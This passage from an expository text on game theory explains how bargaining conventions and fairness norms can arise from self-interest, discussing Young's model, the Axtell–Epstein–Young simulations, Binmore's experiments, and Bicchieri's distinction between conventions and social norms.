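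Any division can become a convention, because a player who expects the other side to demand 0.7 does best by demanding 0.3. But some conventions are easier to upset than others. Suppose that landlords usually get x, and that a fraction f of the tenants in a landlord's sample demanded slightly more than their usual share, by an amount d. A landlord who insists on x earns x(1 − f) on average, while one who gives way earns x − d. Giving way is therefore better when

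f > d/x

Tenants give way to greedy landlords when f is above d/(1 − x). If d is 0.05 and landlords get 0.7, tenants give way once about 17 per cent of landlords ask for more, while landlords give way once about 7 per cent of tenants do. The richer side gives way more easily because it concedes a smaller part of its share. At an equal split, each side gives way once 10 per cent of the other side asks for more. Every other division can be upset by fewer mistakes, so over the very long run the groups spend most of their time at or near an equal split.

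Young's model comes closer than the Q-learning simulation to deriving an equal split from self-interest. Players choose from a long list of possible demands, care only about their own payoff and copy nobody. But the result depends on how much each side knows about past bargains. If landlords see twice as many as tenants do, it takes twice as many mistakes to make up a given fraction of the landlords' sample, and the most stable division gives landlords two-thirds. Equal splits return if people sometimes change groups, because both sides then have similar information.

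The game also differs from the ultimatum game in that a tenant who demands less gets less, whereas a responder who lowers the acceptance threshold still receives the whole offer. This difference removes the drift towards lower thresholds that made fair play fragile in several other models.

### Conventions that are unfair

Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Young simulated a simpler version in which players could demand 30, 50 or 70 out of 100. A demand of 30 always succeeds, 50 succeeds unless the other player demands 70, and 70 succeeds only against 30. Players remembered a limited number of past opponents and usually chose the demand that would have earned the most against them.

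When all players looked alike, they often settled on demanding 50 each. Axtell and colleagues then gave each player one of two colours and let players remember how each colour had behaved. The colours meant nothing at the start and had no effect on payoffs, but in some runs one colour came to demand 70 from the other, which demanded 30. Players of the same colour could still share equally among themselves. Neither side could gain by changing its demand alone.

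The stability of each convention depends on the payoffs. Under the equal convention, a player switches from demanding 50 to demanding 30 only if more than 40 per cent of remembered opponents demanded 70. Under the unequal convention, a member of the favoured group switches from 70 to 50 once more than 29 per cent of remembered opponents from the other group demanded 50. The unequal convention is therefore easier to upset, but upsetting it still takes many mistakes close together. When players have long memories, the unequal convention can last for an extremely long time.

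To overturn an unfair convention, members of the disadvantaged group have to make demands that cost them money, much as the Q-learning responder had to refuse low offers. But in a group, one player's refusals barely change what opponents expect from the other members. Every member would gain if the group held out, but each does better by leaving the others to make the costly demands. Reward maximisation can therefore keep an unfair convention in place even when most people on one side would be better off without it.

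### Fairness as a way of choosing an equilibrium

In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) argues that our ancestors played a repeated "game of life" with infinitely many efficient equilibria, and that fairness norms evolved as a way of choosing one of them. Each player then follows the norm out of self-interest, because the others do. On this view, norms are compatible with payoff maximisation, and they determine which of the many possible equilibria people expect.

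In an experiment that Binmore and three colleagues published in 1993, players made simultaneous demands in a bargaining game with many equilibria. They first played ten practice games against computer programs, which drew different groups towards different outcomes, and then played each other for thirty rounds. Each group began with the outcome it had practised and ended at an equilibrium, though not always the same one. The researchers had tried to establish equal payoffs in one group, but that outcome was not an equilibrium and didn't last. Afterwards, players tended to call their own group's final outcome fair.

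This is good evidence that ideas of fairness can follow from what pays, at least in an unfamiliar game. Players adapted less readily in a later experiment described by Binmore and Swierzbinski, in which two players took turns at random to make offers. Self-interest favoured payoffs of either 8 and 2 or 4 and 4, depending on which player was more patient. Players who had practised the unequal outcome moved steadily towards the equal one when self-interest favoured it. Those who had practised the equal outcome hardly moved towards the unequal one over sixteen games. Binmore and Swierzbinski added a small bias towards equality to their model, which would explain the difference. They attribute the bias to some players being slow to give up a norm they had learned elsewhere.

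Binmore's theory needs the game of life to continue long enough for people to fear future losses. *The Social Contract, the Game of Life* examines what happens if the players know the game will end. The paper finds three workable ways to analyse that case, each with different consequences for his account of morality.

### A rival to reward or a product of it?

Bicchieri's distinction between conventions and social norms helps show how far reward maximisation can explain fair bargaining. When two people bargain repeatedly and each expects the other to insist on half, demanding half is a convention that maximises each person's reward. Reward learning can produce this convention, as Young's model and the Q-learning simulations show. When one of them refuses a stranger's offer of 20 per cent, the same rule has become a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, and following it no longer maximises material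 reward, since the person refusing gives up the 20 per cent.

For the convention to become a norm, a person has to treat a stranger's offer as the same kind of situation as everyday bargaining. The Q-learners in *Decoding fairness* can't do this, because what they learn from one partner doesn't carry over to another. They also have no beliefs about what others think they ought to do. A reward learner that could recognise similar situations might apply the convention to strangers, but it should drop it after finding that refusing strangers' offers earns nothing.

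A norm could also explain why Cooper and Dutcher's responders refused low offers more often as they gained experience. Responders who have seen mostly fair offers have more reason to believe that others follow the norm, so a low offer looks more like a violation. But Cooper and Dutcher didn't measure expectations, so this is a guess.

*Social Norms* (Grose and Paternotte, 2013) argues that the two accounts can't be combined by using Binmore to explain where norms come from and Bicchieri to explain how people act on them. Bicchieri models a single encounter in which the norm changes what players want, while Binmore models repeated play in which players want the same things throughout. A responder in Binmore's model therefore punishes to protect future payoffs, whereas one in Bicchieri's may refuse simply because the proposer has broken a rule that both of them recognise.

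The objection is sound if the two theories are meant to describe the same choice. It has less force if payoffs shaped the rule over many years and people then came to value following it. But this requires people to start caring about a rule they once followed only because it benefited them. Lahno's *Norms as Equilibria* argues that traditional rational choice theory can't fully explain how such rules motivate people, even if it can explain which rule a society adopts.
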